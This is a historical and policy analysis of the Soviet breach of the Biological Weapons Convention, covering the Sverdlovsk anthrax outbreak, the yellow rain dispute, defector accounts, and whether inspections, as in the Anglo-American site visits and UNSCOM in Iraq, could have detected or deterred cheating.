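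There may also have been no coherent plan. The University of Maryland slides raise the possibility that this was an acquisition programme "run amok", which produced research and factories without a clear idea of how anyone would use the results. They also report that the Ministry of Defence was "not enthused" about the new direction and partly kept to older methods. Zilinskas, by contrast, thinks that probably nobody in the General Staff opposed acquiring weapons of this kind, although he describes officers who wanted to close the old programme.

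If the programme did run out of control, it is a weaker example for the sceptics than it appears. Their argument concerns a state that breaks its promise because it values a weapon highly. The Soviet state spent heavily on biological weapons, but perhaps because a few well-placed people wanted the budget.

### Why Soviet officials doubted Nixon

The American renunciation should have made the new Soviet programme harder to justify, especially since American and foreign journalists watched the United States destroy its stocks. But Soviet officials seem not to have believed that the American programme was over, or at least acted as if they did not.

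In August 1972 Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, led a delegation of four to Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former centre of the American biological weapons programme, where cancer researchers were taking over the buildings. He later complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. Nicholas Wade, who covered it for *Science*, wondered whether the visitors suspected that the weapons work was continuing. Petrovsky's reaction shows that the Americans made little impression, but it cannot help explain the original decision, because the Soviet Union had already signed the treaty and, on any of the dates Zilinskas considers, had already decided to expand its programme.

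The KGB told the programme's scientists that the Americans had never stopped developing biological weapons. Everyone interviewed for the standard history who had worked in the secret laboratories had attended such briefings, though some found them a crude appeal to patriotism. According to the University of Maryland slides, the briefers never produced evidence. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the BWC and heard that America was breaking it, while those at Biopreparat said no one had told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles that banned the weapons and required states to destroy them.

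The briefings are weak evidence of what the leadership thought. Smithson reports that scientists at one clearance level heard that they were only defending the country against an aggressive American programme, then learned at the next level that the work was offensive. The KGB had reason to tell a story that made people willing to do the work, whether or not it believed the story.

There is a better case that the generals were misinformed. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, sometimes gave the General Staff wildly exaggerated figures for American forces, which the General Staff passed on to the Politburo to win money for its projects. Zilinskas infers that something similar happened with biological weapons. He thinks the heads of the KGB and GRU would have known from their own raw reports that the American programme had ended, but may not have told anyone else. If so, the people who approved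 the Soviet programme may have sincerely believed that the American one was continuing, even if the people who briefed them knew it was not.

The supposed American programme was also hard to disprove. People who believed in it accepted that the government laboratories had closed but said the work had moved to universities and companies. This claim had some basis, because before 1969 the US Army had placed 288 contracts for its biological programme with 73 educational institutions and another 440 with 181 firms. But Leitenberg says it seems clear that Soviet intelligence never found any secret American effort between 1971 and 1992.

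Some Soviet officials may have believed that Nixon had ended the American programme and seen a chance to gain a one-sided advantage. The University of Maryland slides list this among the possible motives, citing Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected, and summarise it as "pure cynical deception". This explanation requires no misunderstanding between the two countries, and the public evidence cannot rule it out.

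### The American deception operations

American agencies may have contributed to the disbelief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research to mislead Soviet scientists. They kept going after Nixon's announcement, using a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish". The National Security Council and the CIA found out about it only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

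At a conference in 2001, Garthoff said that an FBI and Army double-agent operation might have spurred the Soviets to produce more lethal chemical and biological agents, according to Ramsay in *Cold War Stories*. He was referring to the case of Joseph Cassidy, an army sergeant whom the FBI had presented to a Soviet naval attaché as a potential recruit in 1959. That operation was mainly about nerve gas, so it is only indirect evidence about germ weapons.

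According to Blakemore, the biological deception used other agents, including Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer who spied for the United States for nearly 25 years. His position would have made a false report credible, and so would real American activity in the 1960s, when the Soviets apparently observed a biological test near Johnston Island in the Pacific. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012) links the deception to that test, but also argues that Soviet officials were convinced of American cheating mainly because they would have cheated in the Americans' place.

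The false messages arrived between late 1969 and mid-1971, while the Soviet leadership was still deciding, so they could have influenced the decision. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that Soviet officials appeared to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they falsely believed that America was doing the same. This belief "may have led to the massive expansion" of the anthrax work, they wrote, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

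Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that he had interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists and concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements can be true if the false reports enlarged one part of the programme but did not cause the leadership to start it.

His evidence for the second conclusion is mostly that no available Central Committee document mentions the deception and no one he interviewed had heard of it. But those documents date from 1986 onwards, some 15 years after the messages, and many of the people he interviewed would not have seen GRU reports. It is also unclear how the Americans ended the operation. The University of Maryland slides treat it as an open question whether they sent a final message and, if so, what it said. If they simply stopped, the last thing they told the Soviets may have been that the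 secret programme was still running. The deception certainly took place, but no one has shown that it changed a Soviet decision.

### What inspections could have changed

Inspections are usually meant to deter cheating. In this case they might also have reassured Moscow, because inspectors in the United States could have shown that the American programme was over. The intelligence officers reportedly argued that a treaty without checks made sense only if the Americans were cheating. A verified treaty would have removed the basis for that argument and given Smirnov's opponents evidence to counter the intelligence reports.

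Whether such reassurance would have helped depends on the Soviet motive. Suppose that in the extended inequality, G > p × C + N, C is 40, N is 3, and inspections raise p, the chance of exposure, from 0.1 to 0.3. G then has to exceed 15 rather than 7. Inspections also convince Moscow that the Americans have stopped, which changes G.

| Invented Soviet motive | G without inspections | G with inspections | Result |
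|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of American weapons | 18 | 6 | Cheats without inspections, complies with them |
| Hope of an advantage | 12 | 18 | Cheats either way |

The frightened state would comply even if inspectors had no chance of catching it cheating, because its G of 6 is below the old threshold of 7. Reassurance has the opposite effect on the opportunist. The higher risk of exposure would have deterred it at a G of 12, but once it is sure that its rival has disarmed, G rises to 18 and it cheats anyway. If Shevchenko was right about Soviet motives, inspections could have worked only by making exposure more likely, and whether they could have done that depends on the inspectors rather than on Soviet motives.

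Soviet leaders would have been difficult to reassure even if fear was their main motive. A visit to Fort Detrick could not disprove a story about secret weapons work at universities and private companies, and few inspection systems would cover hundreds of those. The 1972 visit was a poor test, since the Americans arranged it and a health minister led it, but it suggests that a tour of an empty laboratory would not have been enough. The people who received the evidence would also have had to pass it on to the leaders, and some of them benefited if the American threat seemed larger.

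Inspections would also have come late, because they could not have started before the treaty took effect in March 1975. A Soviet leader who expected them might have hesitated in 1971, but by 1975 Biopreparat had taken over its first factories, and its managers had budgets and careers to protect. In January 1992, after the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union had broken up, the military officials who had run the programme still advised Yeltsin to continue it, according to Leitenberg.

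## How the cheating was noticed and why little followed

Contrary to what people who cite the BWC often say, Western governments suspected the Soviet breach before scientists defected, though the programme's size was largely unknown until then. According to NTI, American and British intelligence agencies suspected the Soviet Union of germ weapons work before the treaty came into force. They identified several possible sites, including Zagorsk, Sverdlovsk, Berdsk and Omutninsk. In March 1980, five years after the treaty took effect, the US government asked Moscow to explain a suspicious anthrax outbreak, but the programme continued for another 12 years.

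The agencies also missed a great deal. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a town in Kazakhstan, reportedly because of a weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye Island. Western intelligence seems not to have known about it at the time.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, is a city in the Urals that had about 1.2 million people in 1979. One of the army's three biological institutes stood in the south of the city on a site called Compound 19. An ordinary army base, a neighbourhood of small houses and a ceramics factory lay south of the compound.

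On Monday 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from the compound into the air. Alibek, who worked on the civilian side of the programme, later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. The first known victims fell ill two days later, and at least 66 people died over the next six weeks.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) gives the fullest account of the local response. Laboratory tests identified anthrax on 11 April, and from the next day most suspected cases went to a single hospital. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Posters and newspapers warned against uninspected meat, which officials confiscated and burned at checkpoints on the roads from the south. Local medical officials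 later said that the KGB had taken the hospital records.

The story about meat was believable. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city died of it that April. People usually catch the disease through the skin, and more rarely by eating infected meat or breathing in spores. Most of the later argument was about how the victims had caught it, because infection through the lungs would point to Compound 19.

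### Washington's question and Moscow's answer

The first public report appeared in October 1979 in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, as Wampler and Blanton (2001) recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified documents. That month the CIA noted rumours of 40 to 60 deaths but thought the evidence too thin to blame an illegal weapons store. Early in 1980 the newspaper added details of an explosion at a military site and about a thousand deaths. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found that there had been roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and that the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had visited the city. The agencies had apparently held this evidence for months without seeing its importance.

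By mid-March, US intelligence analysts had concluded that there was a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active biological warfare programme at the site, as set out in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980). The State Department dissented in part, agreeing that the accident involved weapons stocks but doubting that anyone could show current production. Either stocks or production would have broken the treaty.

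The American embassy raised the matter in Moscow on 17 March, while the parties to the BWC were holding their first review conference in Geneva. The Soviet foreign ministry replied three days later, the day before the conference closed. According to the State Department's *Soviet Reply to Démarche on Sverdlovsk BW Incident* (1980), the ministry blamed an "ordinary outbreak" among animals and the sale of uninspected meat. It denied that there had been any quarantine and said the matter had nothing to do with the BWC. It also cited a Soviet statement of June 1975 that the country possessed none of the agents or weapons the treaty banned, and accused Washington of trying to discredit the treaty.

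Some members of Congress had already wondered what the government would do after a Soviet denial. Earle (1980), head of the American arms control agency, described his private briefings with them in a report to the secretary of state, *Congressional Consultations on BW Convention Compliance Question*. When Senator Frank Church raised this worry, Earle could say only that the government was waiting for the Soviet reply and giving "general consideration to any further steps".

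The Carter administration soon decided to reject the Soviet explanation and seek meetings with senior Soviet biologists, as Beecher (1980) reported in *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim*. Britain was more guarded. In April a minister told the House of Commons that some features of the reports were "puzzling" and that Britain supported American efforts to find out more (Hansard, 1980). Around 1982 American officials wrote a secret 15-page memorandum on the legal issues of formally charging the Soviet Union before international bodies. The United States kept accusing Moscow in speeches and reports but never brought the formal complaint that the treaty allows.

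### The dispute among Western scientists

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was sceptical. Much of the evidence came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that even if spores had escaped, they might have come from lawful defensive research.

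Meselson spent years trying to question the Soviet doctors who had treated the victims. A visit planned for 1983 was cancelled after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, according to a State Department cable. He met four of the doctors in Moscow in 1986, and two of them came to the United States in 1988. They said 96 people had been infected, 79 by eating meat and 17 through the skin, and that 64 had died.

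Wampler and Blanton report that Meselson called this account "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and that in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The study he later co-wrote describes his reaction more cautiously, as a view that the doctors had made a plausible case but needed more evidence. CIA analysts thought the Soviets were still lying. They criticised, for example, the claim that most victims were men because the head of a household got the largest portion of meat.

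This was partly a disagreement about how much proof to require. Intelligence analysts have to judge from whatever evidence they can get, whereas Meselson wanted patient records and autopsies before accepting such a serious charge. His standard was reasonable for a scientist, but it favoured the Soviet government, which held the records and kept foreigners out of the city.

### What the 1994 study found

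Meselson's team finally reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and returned in August 1993. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. The most important was a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate their families. The team also visited the graves, interviewed relatives and survivors, and used the notes that local pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies.

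They removed three people from the list because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man whose autopsy did, bringing the total to 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

The researchers then tried to work out where each person had been during the day in the first week of April. They had home and work addresses for 66 of the 77 patients. When they placed most people with jobs at work and pensioners at home, 57 fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it. Eighteen of the 77 patients worked at the ceramics factory.

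Five patients provided strong evidence, though they seemed not to fit because they lived and worked elsewhere. Relatives said the men had attended army reserve classes at the base next to Compound 19, and one family had a diary showing that the classes began on Monday 2 April. The men went home each evening, so they probably breathed in the spores during the day that week.

Weather records narrowed the date further, to 2 April, the only day between the start of the classes and the first illnesses when the wind blew along the strip. It came from the north for most of that day and seldom did so during the rest of the month. Livestock had died in six villages on the same line, as far as 50 kilometres from the compound. Contaminated meat would be very unlikely to reach people and animals only along the path of one day's wind.

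"This is definitive proof," Meselson said in the Moscow Times article *Anthrax probe points to military lab*. He accepted the intelligence agencies' main conclusion, but his evidence also showed that they were wrong about several details.

| Question | Soviet doctors, 1988 | American intelligence, 1979–1986 | Meselson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Infected livestock | Compound 19 | Compound 19 |
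| Main route | Eating meat | Breathing in spores, then eating meat | Breathing in spores |
| Deaths | 64 | Reports ranged from 40 to 2,000 | At least 66 |
| Amount released | None | 10 kilograms or more | Less than a gram |

Analysts had included contaminated meat in their own explanation because people kept dying for weeks, and they thought inhaled anthrax killed sooner. Meselson and colleagues found that some victims had fallen ill as long as 43 days after exposure. The CIA had also thought it suspicious that the army had dealt with the outbreak almost alone, but the study found that soldiers played little or no part in the medical response.

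The amount of anthrax released is still disputed. A very small release could have come from defensive research, and the study did not establish what Compound 19 had been doing. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's estimate. Alibek said the compound had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale. The study proved where the anthrax came from, but the evidence of a treaty violation comes mainly from former insiders.

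### The yellow rain accusation

In a speech in Berlin on 13 September 1981, Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of a much more shocking breach. He alleged that Moscow had supplied its allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins, which are poisons produced by fungi (Tucker 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). The name "yellow rain" came from the yellow droplets that refugees from Laos said had fallen from aircraft. In February 1982 a CIA estimate concluded that the Soviets had developed these toxins and helped to turn them into weapons, and that chemical and toxin attacks had killed thousands of people since at least 1976.

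The Congressional Research Service's *Yellow Rain and Related Issues* listed two claims that the accusation required proof of: that someone had used such weapons, and that the Soviet Union was involved. The first claim came into doubt when Meselson and other scientists examined samples of the yellow spots and concluded that they were the pollen-filled droppings of wild honeybees. Most outside experts now consider the charge mistaken or at least unproved, although the American government kept repeating it for years.

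The yellow rain charge also made the Sverdlovsk charge harder to believe. Both came from the same agencies, and they often appeared together, including in the 1982 memorandum on bringing a formal complaint. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (September 1988) called the evidence for both "largely discredited". It was right about yellow rain but wrong about Sverdlovsk. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, writes that the failure of the yellow rain charge led many American allies to conclude that Washington could not be trusted with evidence. He adds that allies may also find it easier to argue about evidence than to help punish a violator.

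Within a few years, national intelligence agencies badly underestimated Biopreparat and led the American government to accuse the Soviet Union of attacks that probably never happened. Without inspections, foreign governments had to decide whether to trust the Americans, and sceptics could point to the recent apparent false alarm.

Soviet declarations did not settle the matter either. In October 1987, under the new data exchange, the Soviet Union listed a military microbiology institute with facilities in Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, according to the State Department (1988). The Soviet government described the institute's work as defensive. The declaration officially confirmed the sites Western governments suspected, but they had no way to check the description.

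### Pasechnik's account and the private protests

Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. He described a far larger programme than British and American intelligence had imagined, including work on genetically engineered organisms. Britain quietly shared his account with the United States. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that President George H. W. Bush nevertheless did not raise it with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev when they met at Malta in early December.

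Soviet officials expected questions and disagreed about how to answer them. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information about it. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict all previous Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day the foreign ministry backed down. Each earlier denial had made it harder to tell the truth, because an admission would expose years of lying as well as the programme.

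Western secrecy also did harm. On 1 May 1990, six months after Pasechnik defected, Meselson told a House subcommittee that, to the best of his knowledge, no nation had a stockpile of biological weapons (transcript in House Judiciary Committee, *Biological Weapons Act of 1989; Inter-American Convention on International Commercial Arbitration*, 1990). He presumably knew nothing of Pasechnik's account, which might have changed his mind.

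Two weeks later, on 14 May, the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme. Hoffman calls the letter a very selective account and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another and to Gorbachev as well as to the rest of the world. It is unclear how much Gorbachev had known before.

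On 17 May Secretary of State James Baker raised the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as they drove to Zagorsk, which housed one of the military institutes. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. Bush discussed it privately with Gorbachev at Camp David in June, and Baker handed over another paper in July. On 1 August Shevardnadze gave Baker the answer that Zaikov's group had drafted: "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze later alluded in his memoirs to an unpleasant episode that might have made Baker doubt his honesty.

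The protests led to an exchange of visits that began in January 1991. British and American experts came back more suspicious, and Soviet officials continued to deny everything. The United States also accused Moscow publicly, in its 1990 report on Soviet compliance and at the BWC review conference in 1991, but Soviet leaders never had to answer Pasechnik's detailed account in public.

### Yeltsin's admission and the return to denial

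Alibek, who reached the United States in 1992, had seen more of the programme than Pasechnik. He warned that Russia was continuing parts of it.

Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, began to admit what his predecessors had denied. He had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were correct and that the anthrax had escaped from a biological weapons facility. In a newspaper interview that spring he said, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush," and that experts had done all they could to hide the truth from him.

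When another interviewer asked why he had not spoken earlier, Yeltsin replied that nobody had asked him. He said that after the outbreak he had gone to see Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who telephoned Ustinov and ordered him to scrap the facility. Yeltsin believed the facility had been scrapped, but the military had moved the work to another region. If the story is accurate, the accident led the Soviet Union to relocate the work, whereas the treaty's other members would have wanted it stopped. Wampler and Blanton similarly report that the Soviets replaced the lost production at Sverdlovsk with a new plant at Stepnogorsk.

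In April 1992 Yeltsin signed a decree banning offensive biological weapons work and a law promising better pensions to the victims' families, who apparently never received them. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a joint statement that allowed further visits, but this process had broken down by 1996.

Russian officials were retreating from the admission well before Putin came to power. In September 1992 the head of the committee that Yeltsin had set up to oversee biological disarmament said he doubted that the anthrax had come from the military site. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior official in the defence ministry's department for biological weapons, told a newspaper that Compound 19 had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. He preferred the theory that someone had staged the outbreak to discredit the institute, and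 said this theory had scored highest in his computer analysis.

Several of his arguments contradict the 1994 study:

- He said nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's own list of the dead included five people who lived in Compound 19.
- He said people had fallen ill 50 kilometres away, but residents of the village at that distance told the researchers that only animals had caught the disease.
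- He said a single release would have killed all its victims within two or three days, but the study found much longer delays between exposure and illness.

The Russian government paid little for withdrawing its admission, and Compound 19 has stayed closed to Western inspectors.

### Ikle's question

In a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Fred Ikle asked what should follow the detection of a violation. Roberts notes that people often treat this as a rhetorical question, although Ikle tried to answer it. He expected sanctions to work better on cautious governments than on reckless ones, and he had little faith in world opinion because he thought people forgot too quickly.

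He also thought a cheater had little to fear from a country that would merely restore its old military position. The cheater would gain if the violation went unnoticed and be no worse off than before if it was caught. To deter cheating, the injured country would have to spend more on defence than it would have without the treaty and accept the risk of a faster arms race.

Neither response was attractive in the Soviet case. Restoring the earlier position would have meant reopening a germ weapons programme that Washington no longer wanted, and the harsher response would have endangered other agreements that mattered more. The American belief that germ weapons had little value had made it easy to accept a treaty without inspections, and it also made a violation hard to punish.

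In the inequality, C lumps together the size of the penalty and the chance that anyone will impose it. Separating that chance as r gives:

**G > p × r × C + N**

Suppose a state is considering cheating, with the invented values G = 10, C = 40 and N = 3. If other states always respond, raising the chance of detection p from 0.1 to 0.5 raises its expected loss from 7 to 23, which is more than G, so it complies. If they respond to only one violation in five, the expected loss at a p of 0.5 is 7, which is less than G, so it cheats. In this example, the weak response cancels the whole benefit of better detection.

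Three things kept r low for the Soviet Union. The first was doubt about the evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that dual-use research was hard to judge from outside, and before 1989 the public case rested heavily on one outbreak that respected scientists attributed to contaminated meat.

The second reason was that Washington always wanted something else from Moscow, or had already fallen out with it. In March 1980, less than three months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, relations were so bad that the Americans had few friendly ties left to threaten to cut, and Moscow could dismiss the charge as part of a wider campaign. In the later 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of running a germ weapons programme, but it was also negotiating a treaty with them on nuclear missiles, which threatened the United States far more directly. By the time Pasechnik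 defected, relations had improved so much that Western leaders did not want to spoil them. They needed Gorbachev's cooperation on the future of Germany, and he was already losing power at home. A public scandal might have weakened him and helped the generals who were hiding the programme.

These choices were defensible, because a president who put germ weapons first in 1990 might have risked the peaceful end of the Cold War over weapons that his own military did not want. Senator Wallop, however, had complained in 1983 that the debate over Soviet violations had become "quibbling over technical and legalistic trivia" and that people were ignoring the state of American defences.

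### The complaint nobody made

The third obstacle was the treaty's complaint procedure. No state lodged a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI over Sverdlovsk or any other Soviet activity. A complainant would have faced a Soviet veto and would have had to submit evidence, some of which came from secret sources.

The milder route, consultation under Article V, also had problems. According to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), the parties agreed in 1980 that a state with a concern could request a meeting of experts, and they settled the details at the review conferences of 1986 and 1991. Requests go to the treaty's depositaries, or official custodians, which are the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, now Russia. At a meeting, states could question Moscow but could not make it open Compound 19.

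In 2022 Russia became the first state to use Article VI, with a complaint about Ukraine. In the Security Council, only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even without a veto.

An American complaint to the Security Council in the 1980s might have achieved more. Moscow could have vetoed an investigation, but only in public, which would have done some damage to its reputation. But the United States would first have had to persuade eight other members that the case was worth investigating, at a time when Britain was calling the reports puzzling and American scientists were defending the Soviet explanation. If it had failed to get nine votes, Moscow could have presented the result as an acquittal.

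## Whether inspections could have caught or deterred the programme

With a right to inspect, the United States would not have needed to seek votes in the Security Council. Two later investigations help to show whether inspections would also have exposed or prevented the programme, as people who cite the Soviet case often assume. British and American experts visited seven of the programme's sites between 1991 and 1994, and United Nations inspectors spent most of the 1990s investigating a much smaller programme in Iraq. Both teams soon found reasons for suspicion. The inspectors in Iraq took four years to find proof, and the visits in Russia ended before the experts had seen the military institutes.

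### Why germ weapons are hard to find

Germ weapons plants contain dual-use equipment and, as Smithson notes, look ordinary from above. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, analysts could identify the bunkers in satellite photographs, but the other buildings showed no sign of the huge weapons factory inside.

Analysts also misjudged places they had already found. American photographs taken in 1957 showed a guarded military site on Vozrozhdeniye Island. In a 1965 intelligence report, analysts still declined to call it a germ weapons test site, partly because its test grids looked small compared with American ones, it had no sophisticated airstrip, and people lived on another island three miles away. They seem to have expected a Soviet test site to resemble an American one.

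A cheater can also destroy the evidence quickly or avoid having much to find. Iraq got rid of its germ weapons in 1991 before United Nations inspectors arrived, and the Soviet reserve factories did not need to hold any weapons in peacetime.

However, a programme meant for a major war is large. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) describes an American plant in Arkansas that, together with the plant that filled its munitions, started with 858 workers and needed two million gallons of water a day. Nobody could hide a factory like that completely. The Soviet Union had less need to hide its factories, because Biopreparat's could pass for part of the drug industry.

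Legal defensive research is the hardest activity to distinguish from weapons work, even by questioning the staff. Some Soviet scientists believed they were working on defences until they received a higher security clearance, so an inspector who interviewed them before then would have heard sincere denials. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several secret American projects, one of which had tested a replica of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal. An inspector who found the replica could not have confirmed that without knowing why the Americans had built it.

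### The visits to Soviet and Russian sites

In January 1991, the first British and American team toured four research institutes, at Obolensk, Lyubuchany, Koltsovo and Leningrad. Later teams saw a veterinary institute at Pokrov and plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk. According to Smithson, the Politburo had approved a plan to show foreigners only sites that staff had cleaned beforehand. Employees memorised cover stories and hid whatever they could move. Gorbachev specified in a separate document that development and production should resume once the visitors had gone.

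The visitors recognised that their hosts were deceiving them. They saw chambers for testing aerosols, buildings protected by banks of earth, and far stricter containment than the work described to them required. Their hosts told them about research on smallpox, although the World Health Organization then allowed only one Soviet laboratory, in Moscow, to keep the virus. The visitors also concluded that the Soviets were misrepresenting their work on plague.

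The visits are encouraging for supporters of inspections, but the visitors had an advantage that ordinary inspectors would lack, because Pasechnik, who had run the Leningrad institute, had already told the British what to look for. Without him, a team might have accepted some of the Soviet explanations, or never have asked to see these institutes.

Inspectors with the wrong background might also have dismissed evidence of the programme's most advanced work when they visited a Soviet laboratory. When Alibek described that work to American officials after defecting, a senior army scientist called it "sheer fantasy". Smithson reports that the debriefers began to believe him only after a veteran of the old American weapons programme joined them.

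The visits were also a chance to reassure Moscow that the American programme was over. A Soviet team that included Alibek toured American sites in December 1991, and he later said the trip had convinced him that the United States no longer had a programme. His superiors were either unconvinced or unwilling to be convinced. When the team returned, military leaders asked Alibek and other senior figures for reports that would help persuade Yeltsin to keep the programme and go on hiding it.

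Under the September 1992 agreement, British and American experts could visit non-military sites in Russia, take samples and interview staff, and Russian experts could do the same in Britain and the United States. The three governments left the terms for visiting military sites to a working group, which had not settled them when the visits stopped. Smithson blames Britain and the United States for not putting enough political or economic pressure on Moscow. At the time, both governments also wanted Russia's help with securing its nuclear weapons, and Yeltsin seemed a better partner than anyone likely to replace him.

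The experts therefore found good evidence about the civilian half of the programme, which Western governments already knew about, and none about the military half. The visits did make cheating more troublesome, since the Soviets had to clean laboratories, interrupt work and rehearse hundreds of people in a false story. In the inequality, these burdens are part of N, what a cheater loses even if nobody finds out.

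### What inspectors worked out in Iraq

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its biological, chemical and long-range missile programmes and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure that it did. UNSCOM had more power than any arms control treaty gives inspectors, because it could go anywhere in the country and Iraq could not freely sell its oil until the Council was satisfied.

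The inspectors started with poor intelligence. Smithson judges how much Western governments had known by what the coalition bombed. Its aircraft hit 19 storage bunkers, none of which held germ weapons, and destroyed an infant milk factory that had nothing to do with the programme. They did not bomb Al Hakam, the main production plant, because nobody had identified it, even though it stood alone in the desert behind heavy security.

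To keep the secret, Iraq converted Al Hakam to make pesticide and animal feed, and required scientists to sign a document accepting that they would be executed if they talked. Some inspectors still suspected from their first visit that the Iraqis were lying.

The best clue was in the purchase records. In 1988 Iraq imported about 40 tons of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow microbes, supposedly for its health ministry. Hospitals use only small amounts, and Iraq could not explain where the rest had gone. By the spring of 1995 UNSCOM was telling the Security Council that Iraq had probably used some of its imports for germ weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

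Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan on 7 August. Within weeks Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads too, and handed over a large number of documents. Smithson puts the totals at 157 bombs and 25 warheads. Before Kamal left, the inspectors had established that there was a programme, but they did not learn how far it had gone until afterwards.

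Smithson argues that the inspections in Iraq disprove the common view that inspections for germ weapons cannot work. They do show that inspectors can uncover a programme without finding a weapon. But the inspectors needed four years and powers that only a defeated country would accept, and Al Hakam kept running under its civilian cover until they had it destroyed in 1996. Iraq's programme employed about 500 people, less than a hundredth of the Soviet total. The larger Soviet programme would have left more clues, but fewer foreign invoices, because the Soviet Union made much of what it needed at home.

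UNSCOM also improved the intelligence it received. The United States lent it satellite and spy-plane photographs, and American analysts at first objected when inspectors' findings contradicted their own. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, arranged for inspectors who had been inside the buildings to go over the photographs with the analysts, and the analysts' interpretations then became more accurate.

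UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Four years later, an American intelligence estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active germ weapons programme, larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. Its claim that Iraq had a fleet of mobile laboratories rested on one defector's account. A new team of inspectors found no such programme in the months before the American-led invasion of March 2003, and American investigators confirmed afterwards that none existed. Without inspectors, governments had underestimated the Soviet programme and then overestimated the Iraqi one, and the overestimate became part of the case for war. Inspections are usually defended as a way to catch violators, but in 2003 their findings would have been just as useful for clearing a suspected state if Washington had believed them.

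### How small chances of detection add up

Inspectors do not need a good chance of success on every visit. If each visit has the same independent chance d of exposing a programme, the chance that at least one of n visits will do so is

**1 − (1 − d)ⁿ**

If inspectors had visited two of the Soviet programme's sites each year from 1975, they would have made 10 visits in five years and 28 by the time Pasechnik defected in 1989.

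| Invented chance that one visit exposes the programme | After 10 visits | After 28 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 40% | 76% |
| 10% | 65% | 95% |

In the earlier example, where G is 10, C is 40 and N is 3, a state that is certain to be punished if exposed complies once the chance of exposure passes 17.5 per cent. Inspectors with a 5 per cent chance of finding the programme on each visit could deter it within five years. If other states punish only one exposed violation in five, the chance of exposure has to pass 87.5 per cent, and only the bottom right-hand figure in the table is that high.

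The calculation probably overstates inspectors' chances of catching the programme, because the visits would not be independent. A cover story that satisfied one team would often satisfy the next, and the host would learn which questions to expect. But inspectors also learn, as UNSCOM did.

### The 1991 proposal to inspect for secrecy

Meselson published his proposal with Martin Kaplan, of the Pugwash disarmament conferences, and Mark Mokulsky, a scientist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, as the BWC's members prepared for their 1991 review conference. They argued that since banned work needs secrecy, states should agree to do no secret work at the sites they declared under the treaty. This would avoid much of the dual-use problem, because inspectors would only have to judge whether a laboratory was open, rather than work out what its equipment was for.

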